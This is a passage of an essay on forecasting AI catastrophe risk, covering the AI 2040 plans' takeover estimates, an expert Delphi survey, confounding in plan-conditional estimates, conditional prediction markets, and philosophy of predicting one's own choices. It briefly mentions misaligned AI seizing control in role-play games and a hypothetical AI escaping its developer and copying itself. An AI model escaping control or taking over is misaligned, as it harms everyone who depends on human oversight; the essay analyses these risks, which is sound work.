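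It is also unclear what Kokotajlo's 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A refers to. According to Hamamoto, the authors individually put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which leaves a higher takeover risk of 19–30%. Kokotajlo may have had in mind a narrower outcome, such as extinction, or a better-run version of the plan. Replacing 15% with 30% in the sum above adds only 1.5 points to the overall estimate, because Plan A is so unlikely, but the difference matters much more to someone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A.

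In October, Hamamoto also reported a lower range for Plan A's adoption, 3–15%, than the 5–20% given with the July interview. With the risks used above, a drop of two to five points in the chance of Plan A raises the overall estimate by one to three points. The authors may have lost some hope, though the news in between was, if anything, encouraging for them. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The two ranges may instead measure different things, because "or something like it" covers more futures than the definition in Lifland's supplement.

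### What counts as Plan A

Some parts of Plan A are much less likely than others, so it matters how much "something like it" covers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the least likely part was probably total research transparency, under which companies publish records of what happens in the data centres where they train AI. Some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed, because auditors might not recognise dangerous work. If he is right on both points, the version of Plan A that governments are most likely to adopt lacks a part he considers essential.

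The project has seen something like this in role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of roughly a hundred games, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the ones that began in the middle of a race. But in one recent game, the players restricted computing power without requiring transparency. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, so alignment made little progress. A new US administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened roughly twice.

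These games cannot measure the risk, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned. But they show that "Plan A" can mean anything from a handshake between two presidents to a working deal with full transparency. If the 5–20% includes deals without transparency, and the 15% risk applies only to deals with it, combining the two in one formula understates the danger.

The boundary between Plan A and other plans is also unclear. The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed banning new data centres while letting companies keep improving their algorithms. AI 2040 recommends nearly the reverse, but Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with Davidson's version and suggested calling it "AA". In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked why governments should not destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Someone replied that this was a variant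 of Plan S and might be as good as Plan A or better. Under that classification, a world that dismantled its chip industry would count as one where Plan A did not happen, and so would be part of the default world, along with the race that the authors fear most.

One plan can also turn into another. In August 2026 the authors suggested that it might be good for the United States to start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement later. The officials who write the first American rules will not know which plan they are carrying out, because that depends on whether China joins. If China never joins, it is Plan C+, with a takeover risk of 55% on Lifland's figures, and if China does, it becomes something like Plan A, at 28%.

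Lifland's risks assume that governments attempt each plan from early 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If they do, the deal in the scenario would start after the event it is supposed to prevent. He now wishes the scenario had shown American regulation coming first, partly because it could start sooner.

Plan A as written also assumes unusually good government. Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, describes an America "blessed with some extra foresight and determination" in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A government like that would probably make most other plans safer too, so the deal itself doesn't account for all of the difference in risk between Plan A and Plan D.

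The letters also mean different things in different documents, so anyone who quotes "the risk under Plan A" has to say whose Plan A it is. Greenblatt's 2025 list gave a takeover risk of 7% under its Plan A. Among the individual estimates for AI 2040's Plan A, which appear to include his, the lowest is 19%. He may have become more pessimistic within a year, but the two plans also differ. The earlier one assumes ten years of heavy investment in safety, while the estimates for AI 2040 allow for many ways of carrying out the deal, some of them poor.

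### A survey with two scenarios

Greenblatt estimated every risk in his list, and Lifland estimated every risk in the table for AI 2040. If one person misjudges how hard alignment is, all of that person's figures will be wrong in the same direction. Any overall estimate calculated from them will then be wrong too, though the ranking of the plans can still be right. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. People who recommend a plan may also be inclined to see a large difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, and here they estimated both.

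*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoided this dependence on one person by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

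The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. These answers are no-further-effort estimates. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with the risks, so the answers are plan-conditional estimates for a loosely described plan.

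Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for some of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
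| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

A catastrophe in this study can be much smaller than an existential one. It could involve more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also acknowledged that these harms might not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 17% for misaligned AI and Lifland's takeover risks cover different outcomes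 and time limits, so comparing them doesn't show that the experts were more optimistic.

The fall from 18 risks to five makes the mitigations sound more effective than the experts thought they would be. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and many dropped from just above the 10% line to just below it. Saeri and colleagues described the 10% as a reference level and warned that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The average severity of harm is a steadier measure. It fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with a median of 0.44.

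It would also be a mistake to treat the 18 risks as independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The researchers did not ask for that combined probability, and they cautioned against inferring it, because the risks probably rise and fall together. A single cyberattack using AI could count under several headings.

The same people judged both scenarios, so differences between panels cannot explain the fall. But people who have just rated a world without new safeguards will probably give a lower number for a world with them, whether or not they have any particular safeguard in mind. The risks with the highest initial estimates tended to fall the most. Saeri and colleagues offered three possible reasons: those risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or their estimates may have had more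 room to fall. The study's design makes it impossible to determine which of these reasons apply.

The researchers acknowledged the panel's limits. They had recruited specialists in AI risk, who tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Some of the experts had volunteered, and may have been more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but most of the difference from the panel's estimates could come from the tournaments' much stricter definition of catastrophe, which required 800 million deaths.

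The main obstacle to working out an overall estimate is that the study's methods describe no question about how likely either scenario was. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and each had a 50% chance, the overall estimate for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%. But governments might do far more than in the "pragmatic" scenario, or companies might abandon precautions they already take. The overall estimate could then fall outside the 12% to 21.5% range.

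Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. They thought that a detail such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers without meaning much even to experts. They accepted that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing, and another a binding law with inspections. An expert who doubts that governments will do much might also have pictured a weak package and so given a high risk. That estimate would then reflect doubts about whether people will act, though it was supposed to assume they had. The experts also did not say which measures would work, so a government could not learn from the survey how to bring the risk down from 21.5% to 12%.

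## Why worlds where a plan is carried out differ in other ways

An expert who imagines a world with "pragmatic mitigations" may also imagine governments that heed warnings and hire competent inspectors, since governments that adopt sensible AI rules probably do those things too. Part of the lower risk would then come from the governments' caution, which would be there with or without the rules. Greenblatt's risk estimates for his plans have the same problem, because he ordered the plans by the political will they need.

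### Cautious and racing worlds

Suppose a fifth of possible worlds are cautious, meaning governments and companies take the danger seriously, and the rest are racing. People carry out a certain plan in half of the cautious worlds but in only 5% of the racing ones. The plan lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points in both, from 15% to 10% in a cautious world and from 50% to 45% in a racing one. Out of 1,000 worlds, the results are as follows.

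| Kind of world | Plan carried out? | Worlds | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Yes | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Cautious | No | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Racing | Yes | 40 | 45% | 18 |
| Racing | No | 760 | 50% | 380 |

The plan goes ahead in 140 worlds, and 28 of those end in catastrophe, so the plan-conditional estimate is 20%. It does not go ahead in the other 860, and 395 of those end in catastrophe, so the default-world estimate is about 46%. The two estimates differ by about 26 points, although the plan lowers the risk by only 5 points in either kind of world.

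The other 21 points arise because people carry out the plan more often in cautious worlds. About 71% of the worlds with the plan are cautious, compared with 12% of the worlds without it. If people had dropped the plan in the 140 worlds with it, 35 of them, or 25%, would have ended in catastrophe. That is 21 points below the 46% in the worlds without the plan, and the plan's effect is only the further drop from 25% to 20%.

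Both conditional estimates are still correct, and together they give the right overall estimate of about 42%. But the gap between them shouldn't be treated as the benefit of pushing for the plan. Someone who treated it that way would expect a campaign that made the plan ten percentage points more likely to be carried out to lower the overall risk by 2.6 points. If the campaign didn't change how cautious governments and companies were, it would lower the risk by only half a point.

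### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for the difference between observing a condition and bringing it about. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains it with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't cause rain. P(rain | low) is the probability of rain when someone finds the barometer low, and P(rain | do(low)) is the probability when someone sets it low by hand.

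Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use the example of a garden sprinkler that people run more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who switches it on can't infer either from having done so. To calculate the effect of switching it on, Galles and Pearl delete the rule that links the season to the sprinkler, fix the sprinkler at "on", and leave every other rule alone, so the seasons keep their original probabilities.

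The same operation on the worked example deletes the link between caution and the plan, so one world in five stays cautious whether or not the plan goes ahead:

P(catastrophe | do(plan)) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 38%

P(catastrophe | do(no plan)) = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 43%

The difference is now 5 points, which is the plan's actual effect. Caution is a confounder, meaning it affects both whether the plan is carried out and the outcome.

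Medical researchers see this effect in patients who follow instructions. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis of women who received a placebo in a trial. Those who took less than 80% of their pills died at 1.56 times the rate of those who took more, and broke their hips at twice the rate. The pills had no active ingredient, so the women who took them regularly must have differed in other ways, such as their health or habits. Another study found that people who took their placebo reliably also had fewer car and workplace accidents.

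Researchers can adjust for such differences if they have measured what causes them. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that such adjustments can be trusted when made with modern methods of reweighting patients. They reanalysed the placebo group of a trial whose results had persuaded many researchers that no such adjustment could be trusted. But they had records of many patients, while AI forecasters have only one world to observe. Forecasters therefore have to use judgement to estimate how many worlds are cautious and how much safer those worlds are.

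### Desperate measures and tested ones

Selection can also make a useful plan look harmful. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 worlds an AI system escapes its developer's control and begins copying itself, and that the risk of catastrophe in those worlds is 60%. Governments shut down the large data centres in half of them, which lowers the risk there from 60% to 40%. In the other 800 worlds nothing so alarming happens, nobody considers a shutdown, and the risk is 10%.

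The risk of catastrophe given a shutdown is 40%. Without one, 60 of the 100 remaining emergencies and 80 of the 800 calm worlds end in catastrophe, for a total of 140 out of 900, or about 16%. The shutdown removes 20 points of risk wherever governments use it, but comparing 40% with 16% makes it seem to add 24. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a 2026 essay, gives an economic example. If a government passes a bailout before a possible crisis, people will conclude that a crisis is near, so forecasts conditional on the bailout will be gloomy even if the bailout helps.

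If people adopt a plan only after learning that it works, its effect can look too large, even when every world is equally dangerous to begin with. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a law that will raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if the answer is 10%. The forecast given the law is therefore 10%, but if the president signed the law without the study, the chance would be 9% on average. An AI company that adopts a safety test only after a successful trial creates the same bias.

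In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out a related way to misread estimates of recovery. A safeguard might mainly prevent catastrophes that humanity could have recovered from. The remaining catastrophes would be worse, so the chance of recovering from a catastrophe that did occur would fall, even though the safeguard had made the world safer overall.

### The dispute over conditional markets

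The difference between seeing and doing is central to an argument about whether betting can guide policy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a conditional prediction market, the organiser cancels the bets and returns the money unless some condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running one such market for each option before a decision, then choosing the option with the best forecast. He calls government by this method "futarchy".

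In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objected that prices in conditional prediction markets show only which events tend to happen together. One market at the time put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought this gap probably did reflect the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft fighting each other. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people knew, and so more likely to take other risks. Traders who wanted to make money had to account for both. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described a hypothetical case in which the choice of president has no effect on whether North Korea attacks, yet the risk of an attack is one in three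 if one candidate wins and one in four if the other does.

Hanson had known about the problem for years. The slides of his talk *Conditional Markets* list it as "decision selection bias". In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argued that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the people deciding use information that the prices do not include. He therefore recommended letting insiders trade, keeping the moment of decision short and announcing it in advance, or letting the prices determine the decision. He also thought serious distortions were rare.

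Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that letting market prices determine the decision would not be enough to ensure the better choice. Suppose there are two coins, and the organiser will flip whichever has the higher-priced contract. The contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will stay high and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, A will be flipped instead, and the trader will get the money back.

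Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and announced B's true nature a day before the markets closed. The traders bid B far above A until the announcement, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Changing the payouts doesn't help either, according to a theorem in Dynomight's post. If the organiser cancels all bets when the price is too low, a trader's earnings never depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Two traders who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price, so we can't tell from the price which of them is right. One commenter replied that the distortion shrinks for an option that is about to win, because its buyers can no longer count on a refund. On that view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the market might still pick the best option.

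Hanson conceded the coin examples. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* explains that in both the original experiment and a harder variant, prices are set first, information is revealed next, and the decision is made last. His advice about this order was "Don't do that." If the timing of the decision isn't known in advance, he suggested holding a market just before each moment it could be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

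Hanson and Dynomight agree about more than the titles of their posts suggest. Dynomight asked in the comments whether Hanson was claiming that prices generally converge on the causal probability, and Hanson did not say that they do. He answered that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of probability, but did not say which kind. They still disagree about how often real decisions can meet Hanson's conditions. A company choosing between two suppliers might meet them, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI would find it much harder because it acts on classified information, takes months, and could hardly let its officials bet on the result.

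The 2026 essay with the bailout example goes further than Dynomight and argues that a market can create the bias even when nobody has inside information. Its example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would waste half a billion dollars. If traders believe that only a thriving country would approve the statue, they will bid up the contracts that pay out given approval, and the statue gets approved. It is unclear how often traders would settle on beliefs like this, and the essay's only large-scale evidence is weak. Ford once ran markets on how well customers would like new car features if it tested them. Traders greatly overvalued the unpopular features, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford also left some of the features out of its customer research and may have just cancelled those markets.

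Some traders may also gain by changing the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by causing a worse option to win.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

Dynomight's main remedy is to randomise. The organiser rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, the organiser cancels all bets and decides however they like, including by looking at the prices. On a 20, the organiser decides by coin toss and the bets stand. Because bets count only when the choice is random, and so reveals nothing about the people making it, traders have to forecast the effect of the choice itself, which is the "do" probability.

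The bets must stand only in the cases decided by chance. If a policy wins approval in 90% of good economies, and the organiser decides one case in twenty by coin toss but lets all the bets stand, approval in good economies falls only to 88%. The same problem affects Hanson's alternative, which is to reject at random 5% of the changes that a market would have accepted. The bets would have to depend on the rejection being random, because otherwise changes rejected by lot are mixed in with changes rejected for being bad.

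However, manipulation is more tempting when bets rarely count. The essay about the bronze bull considers two contractors competing for public work, where 1% of markets are settled at random and officials otherwise choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that bet to raise its own price would risk its money in only 0.5% of cases and win the work by influencing officials in 79%, so it could afford to stake almost 160 times the value of the contract. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and making the rewards in the rest a thousand times larger, so that other traders would still gain as much on average from correcting a false price. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that it had been taken.) A commenter doubted that traders would tie up money in markets that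 almost never pay.

Few of the large plans for AI could be decided by lottery. Dynomight hoped that NATO would not randomise its decision on a no-fly zone, and a treaty between the United States and China is no better suited to randomisation. The other remedies are weaker. Betting on outcomes that come long after the decision ensures that the outcome did not cause the decision, but it does not remove confounding. Hanson has suggested looking only at very close elections, which are almost random, though a close election may itself cause trouble. Separate markets for each level of a confounder would work if everyone agreed on what the confounders were, but each added confounder multiplies the number of markets, and most of the bets would be cancelled.

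### What to ask a forecaster

A forecaster who is not betting can imagine a lottery instead of using a real one. If asked "How likely is catastrophe if the plan goes ahead?", the forecaster may give the 20% from the worked example. A better question is: "Suppose that on 1 March a coin toss decides whether people attempt this plan, and that until then governments, companies and the technology are exactly as they would have been. How likely is catastrophe after heads, and how likely after tails?" A forecaster who believed the example's numbers would answer 38% and 43%.

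The date is included because forecasters should hold fixed only what happened before it. If adopting the plan would make governments more cautious, that caution is part of the plan's benefit, and a forecaster who held it constant would understate the effect. Harmful reactions to the plan, such as a rival speeding up, also count as part of its effect.

Randomising can determine whether people attempt a plan, but not whether they succeed. In a comment on the proposal to cancel 99.9% of markets, one reader asked how much the AI safety movement would grow if the reader wrote the most highly rated Narnia fan fiction. The proposal's author agreed that randomising could not answer this, since nobody can choose to write the most highly rated story. The same problem applies to a test for hidden aims in AI systems. The test is most likely to work in worlds where such aims are easy to detect, and those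 worlds would be safer even without it. Estimates that assume a project succeeds technically are therefore especially likely to exaggerate its contribution.

Some forecasters will find it easier to estimate separately how likely each kind of world is and the risk in each with and without the plan. Whoever combines these estimates needs to give each kind of world the same weight with the plan as without it. It also helps to ask forecasters what else they would conclude about the world if they heard that the plan had gone ahead. If they would conclude a great deal, the difference between their two conditional estimates is a poor measure of the plan's effect.

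The gap between the two estimates sometimes does equal the plan's effect. Galles and Pearl give a sufficient condition: no "back-door path" connects the action to the outcome. Here, that means whatever decides whether the plan goes ahead is connected to the danger only through the plan. A lottery among equally good grant applications meets this condition, and a donor's whim or a lead researcher's illness may come close. The bias is therefore likely to be smaller for a modest research project, which may depend on one funder's taste, than for an international treaty, which governments are unlikely to sign unless they are already worried. The gap is also accurate when the forecaster already knows which kind of world they are in. A forecaster who knew that governments were cautious would give 10% with the plan and 15% without it, and the plan would in fact lower the risk by 5 points.

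For a treaty, even the imagined coin toss can be hard to interpret. Governments determined to race would not sign just because a coin landed heads, and they might cheat if forced to sign. The 45% risk in racing worlds with the plan depends on how the plan came about, whether through a frightening accident, a trade deal or a change of leader. A group that wants a treaty can avoid this problem by estimating the risk with and without its own campaign instead. The difference will be much smaller than the gap between worlds with and without a treaty, but it is the difference that the group's decision would make.

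## When it makes sense to assume that one's plan will be carried out

A group that wants a treaty controls whether it campaigns for one, but not whether governments sign. To compare possible campaigns, the group has to ask what would happen if it ran each one, so it has good reason to assume that it will carry out the campaign it is evaluating. Planners often also assume that governments will sign, because the campaign looks pointless otherwise.

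### Comfortable assumptions

Yudkowsky criticized this habit in an April 2022 essay on how to keep working when humanity's chance of surviving AI looks close to zero. He imagined a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard strong arguments that it cannot work. The reader replies that if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so people may as well act as if the scheme will succeed. A more careful version of the reply is that nothing anyone does matters in the doomed worlds, so acting only has value in worlds where the scheme is feasible.

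One of Yudkowsky's objections was that people who reason like this don't stop at one assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, assume it away because they would be doomed otherwise, and lose count of their assumptions. A researcher who wants to build a test for hidden aims in AI systems might assume that the leading companies will open their models to outsiders, that the method will still work on much more capable systems, and that a regulator will make the companies act on the results. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, all three hold in one world in eight. Ten such assumptions would all hold in one world in 1,024.

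Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the one world where all three assumptions hold and 40% in the other seven. The researcher's overall estimate should then be about 36%, but a researcher who has stopped noticing the assumptions will talk as though it were 10%.

The assumptions may well be correlated, since companies that welcome outsiders probably work under governments that take testing seriously. If the first has a 50% chance of holding, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, there is a 32% chance that all three hold. Multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent can therefore understate that chance, but even at 32%, the researcher is planning for a world that probably won't exist.

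Yudkowsky also thought that the separate probabilities were usually too high. He wrote that in an untested field with so many ways to fail, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has no chance in practice, and one that looked certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance. He gave no data for either figure, and a flat zero is hard to defend for a whole class of plans. But even a much smaller correction matters when several assumptions must all hold. If each 50% should have been 25%, all three hold in one world in 64 rather than one in eight.

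He also expected such schemes to do harm, partly by taking people and money from work that would help in more likely worlds. He wanted people to keep working in the world they actually believed in, so that they would be ready if their pessimism turned out to be wrong somewhere. To keep up morale, he proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which he called "dignity". On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. This lets people feel they have achieved something without believing that they will succeed. It is a poor scale for choosing between those two improvements, though, because the second adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival.

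### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument but found the talk of dying demoralising. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose, so a good player works out which draws could still win and prepares for them.

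Suppose a player has 30 cards left in the deck, and drawing any of three would win the game on the next turn, while drawing any other would lose it. The player should prepare to draw one of those three, although the chance is only 10%. If a spectator asks how likely the player is to win, the answer is still 10%. Ladish stressed that good players do not delude themselves about the odds.

Ladish acknowledged that the slogan might encourage people to assume convenient but unlikely things. He answered that some things have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction, and that working on one of them is different from assuming something because it is convenient. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thought people could reasonably pick one and start on it, even if the others were unlikely to come together in time. In his view, someone who has no out should look for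 one rather than settle for the closest thing to it.

This answer is sound if the chosen part is necessary. Suppose survival requires a reliable test, cooperative companies and a capable regulator, and the last two each have an independent 50% chance of being in place. There is then a 25% chance that both will be in place and survival will depend on the test. The test's builder can state that chance without assuming that the companies will cooperate or that the regulator will be capable.

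But people seldom know which parts are necessary. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader noted that people working on AI, unlike Magic players, do not know their outs, so they will play to the ones they can think of and may ruin others they never noticed. Ladish replied that he currently knew of no outs, only some things that outs might require, and that he was working on those. The reader also worried that hugely damaging plans are much easier to invent than plans that solve the problem, so the slogan could do harm even if it pushed very few people towards drastic action. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to rash plans tended to be bad at carrying them out.

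Working on something that matters only in an unlikely world can be the right choice, as long as the planner accounts for how unlikely that world is. Suppose the test lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, but only if all three assumptions hold, which has a one in eight chance. Its expected benefit is then 3.75 points. If training government inspectors would lower the risk by 5 points whether or not the assumptions hold, the researcher should train inspectors. A researcher who considered only the favourable world would compare 30 with 5 and build the test by mistake. If the training lowered the risk by only 2 points, the researcher should build the test, even though it would take years and would probably never be of use.

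The test's overall effect on risk also includes any harm it does in the other worlds. Suppose companies that ignore the test's results still advertise it as proof that their models are safe, and the advertising raises the risk by 5 points in the seven unfavourable worlds. Building the test would then raise the overall risk by about 0.6 points.

For some choices, a researcher can ignore the possibility that the plan won't be carried out. If two designs for the test cost the same and differ only in how well they work once companies use them, the probability of use affects both equally, so the researcher can choose between them as though use were certain. But this assumption is only for choosing a design. A researcher who tells a journalist that the risk is 10%, when that figure assumes companies will use the test, is wrongly presenting it as their overall estimate of the risk.

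### Probabilities for one's own choices

Some philosophers think that people who are still deciding what to do should not assign any probability to what they will do. If they are right, an execution probability makes no sense for any part of a plan that the estimator is still deciding on.

Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, made it a principle that no mathematical model of a decision should include the decision maker's probabilities for their own acts. He argued that these probabilities play no part in the choice, because people compare what they think each act would lead to and choose the act they like most, however probable it was beforehand. Bets don't reveal the probabilities either. Normally, the odds that people accept show how likely they think something is, but people who bet on their own acts can make themselves win, so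 they will accept whatever the odds if the winnings are large enough to make the act worth doing.

Spohn drew a consequence that bears directly on risk estimates. People who have no probability for an act can't have one for anything that depends on the act, because the first could be calculated from the second. Take someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if a plan goes ahead, 40% if it does not, and 34% overall. Those figures imply that

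P(plan) = (0.40 − 0.34) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 20%

If the plan were entirely up to this person and they had not yet decided, Spohn would allow the 10% and the 40% but not the 34%.

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended the same ban with an argument about betting. Suppose a researcher can write a report or go on holiday, and prefers to write the report. Someone offers a bet that pays $100 if the researcher writes it. Because the researcher prefers writing and can choose it, the researcher would pay up to $100 for the bet. If betting prices measure belief, the researcher must be certain of writing the report. But Levi also held that an option people are certain they won't take is not open to them. The holiday would then stop being an option, and principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoided this result by giving up probabilities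 for one's own options. He thought these probabilities were useless for deliberation, though he did not think it was incoherent to have them.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. Betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but accelerating would be foolish if the motorist might not swerve. Similarly, a researcher who has any doubt that they will write the report should not pay $100 for a chance of getting $100 back.

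Levi replied that his argument covered only people whose choice is sure to take effect. He accepted that people without that control could assign probabilities to what they would do. This saves the argument by narrowing it, since few researchers can finish a two-year project just by choosing to.

Rabinowicz accepted that bets cannot measure people's probabilities for their current options, but concluded only that bets cannot measure some probabilities. He thought people's probabilities for their current options could even be useful, for example by showing them which options they need not spend time considering. He also saw no reason for people to discard a probability when they start deliberating if the evidence for it is as good as it was the day before.

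Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), also argued that people have evidence about what they will choose. Someone choosing between red and white wine knows what they drank on similar evenings, and may notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. It would be strange if onlookers could estimate the choice and the drinker could not. Hájek also rejected Levi's assumption that rational people must be certain of choosing rationally, since sensible people allow for their own mistakes. He thought, too, that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices would rule out too many other probabilities. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, the ban would also stop him from assigning a probability to her worrying. Spohn had noted this consequence, but Hájek counts it against the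 view.

The philosopher James Joyce also defended assigning probabilities to one's own acts, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his argument that beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. People who are deciding may therefore ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. For example, a researcher who has abandoned several projects can set that record aside when deciding whether to start writing this morning. Joyce also thought it is always a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi disagree mainly about words, since Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief and Levi does not.

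Joyce and Levi agree that a person's later choices get no special treatment, and this matters more for planning than their dispute does. Joyce's permission to ignore evidence does not cover "acts that will be the result of future deliberations", and Levi thought people could predict their own later choices as they would anyone else's. Liu and Price found the same limit in a 1929 footnote by Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability. Ramsey thought people could treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, but only by dissociating themselves from their future selves.

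Spohn was more reluctant to let people assign probabilities to their own acts. He read "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" as a forecast about circumstances, such as the weather or someone offering him money to wear them. But he counted something as an act only if it was under the person's complete control in the model. Walking somewhere can count as an act if the model leaves out possible hindrances. Once the model includes the separate steps, arriving is no longer an act, and the walker can assign it a probability.

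A researcher who is deciding today whether to start a two-year project doesn't need a probability that they will start it. But they do need to predict whether they will persist in month nine, when the results are poor and a company is offering a better salary. The obvious evidence is how past projects went, especially since people often overestimate their own follow-through. None of these arguments applies to what a company or a government will do, and Spohn and Levi would expect the researcher to put a probability on that, just as Hájek would.

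An undecided researcher asked for a risk estimate can avoid the dispute by giving two figures, one if they start the project and one if they don't. Anyone who wants an overall estimate can combine the two using their own probability that the researcher will start, since nobody in the dispute objects to predicting what other people will do.

### Professor Procrastinate

If researchers can predict that they will probably give up, they have to decide whether that prediction should affect what they take on. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this problem in 1986 through the case of Professor Procrastinate. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student wants comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments,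 the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else writes mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees and never writes them, the student gets no offer. The professor is able to write the comments, but after agreeing would freely choose not to.

Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say the professor ought to decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better result.

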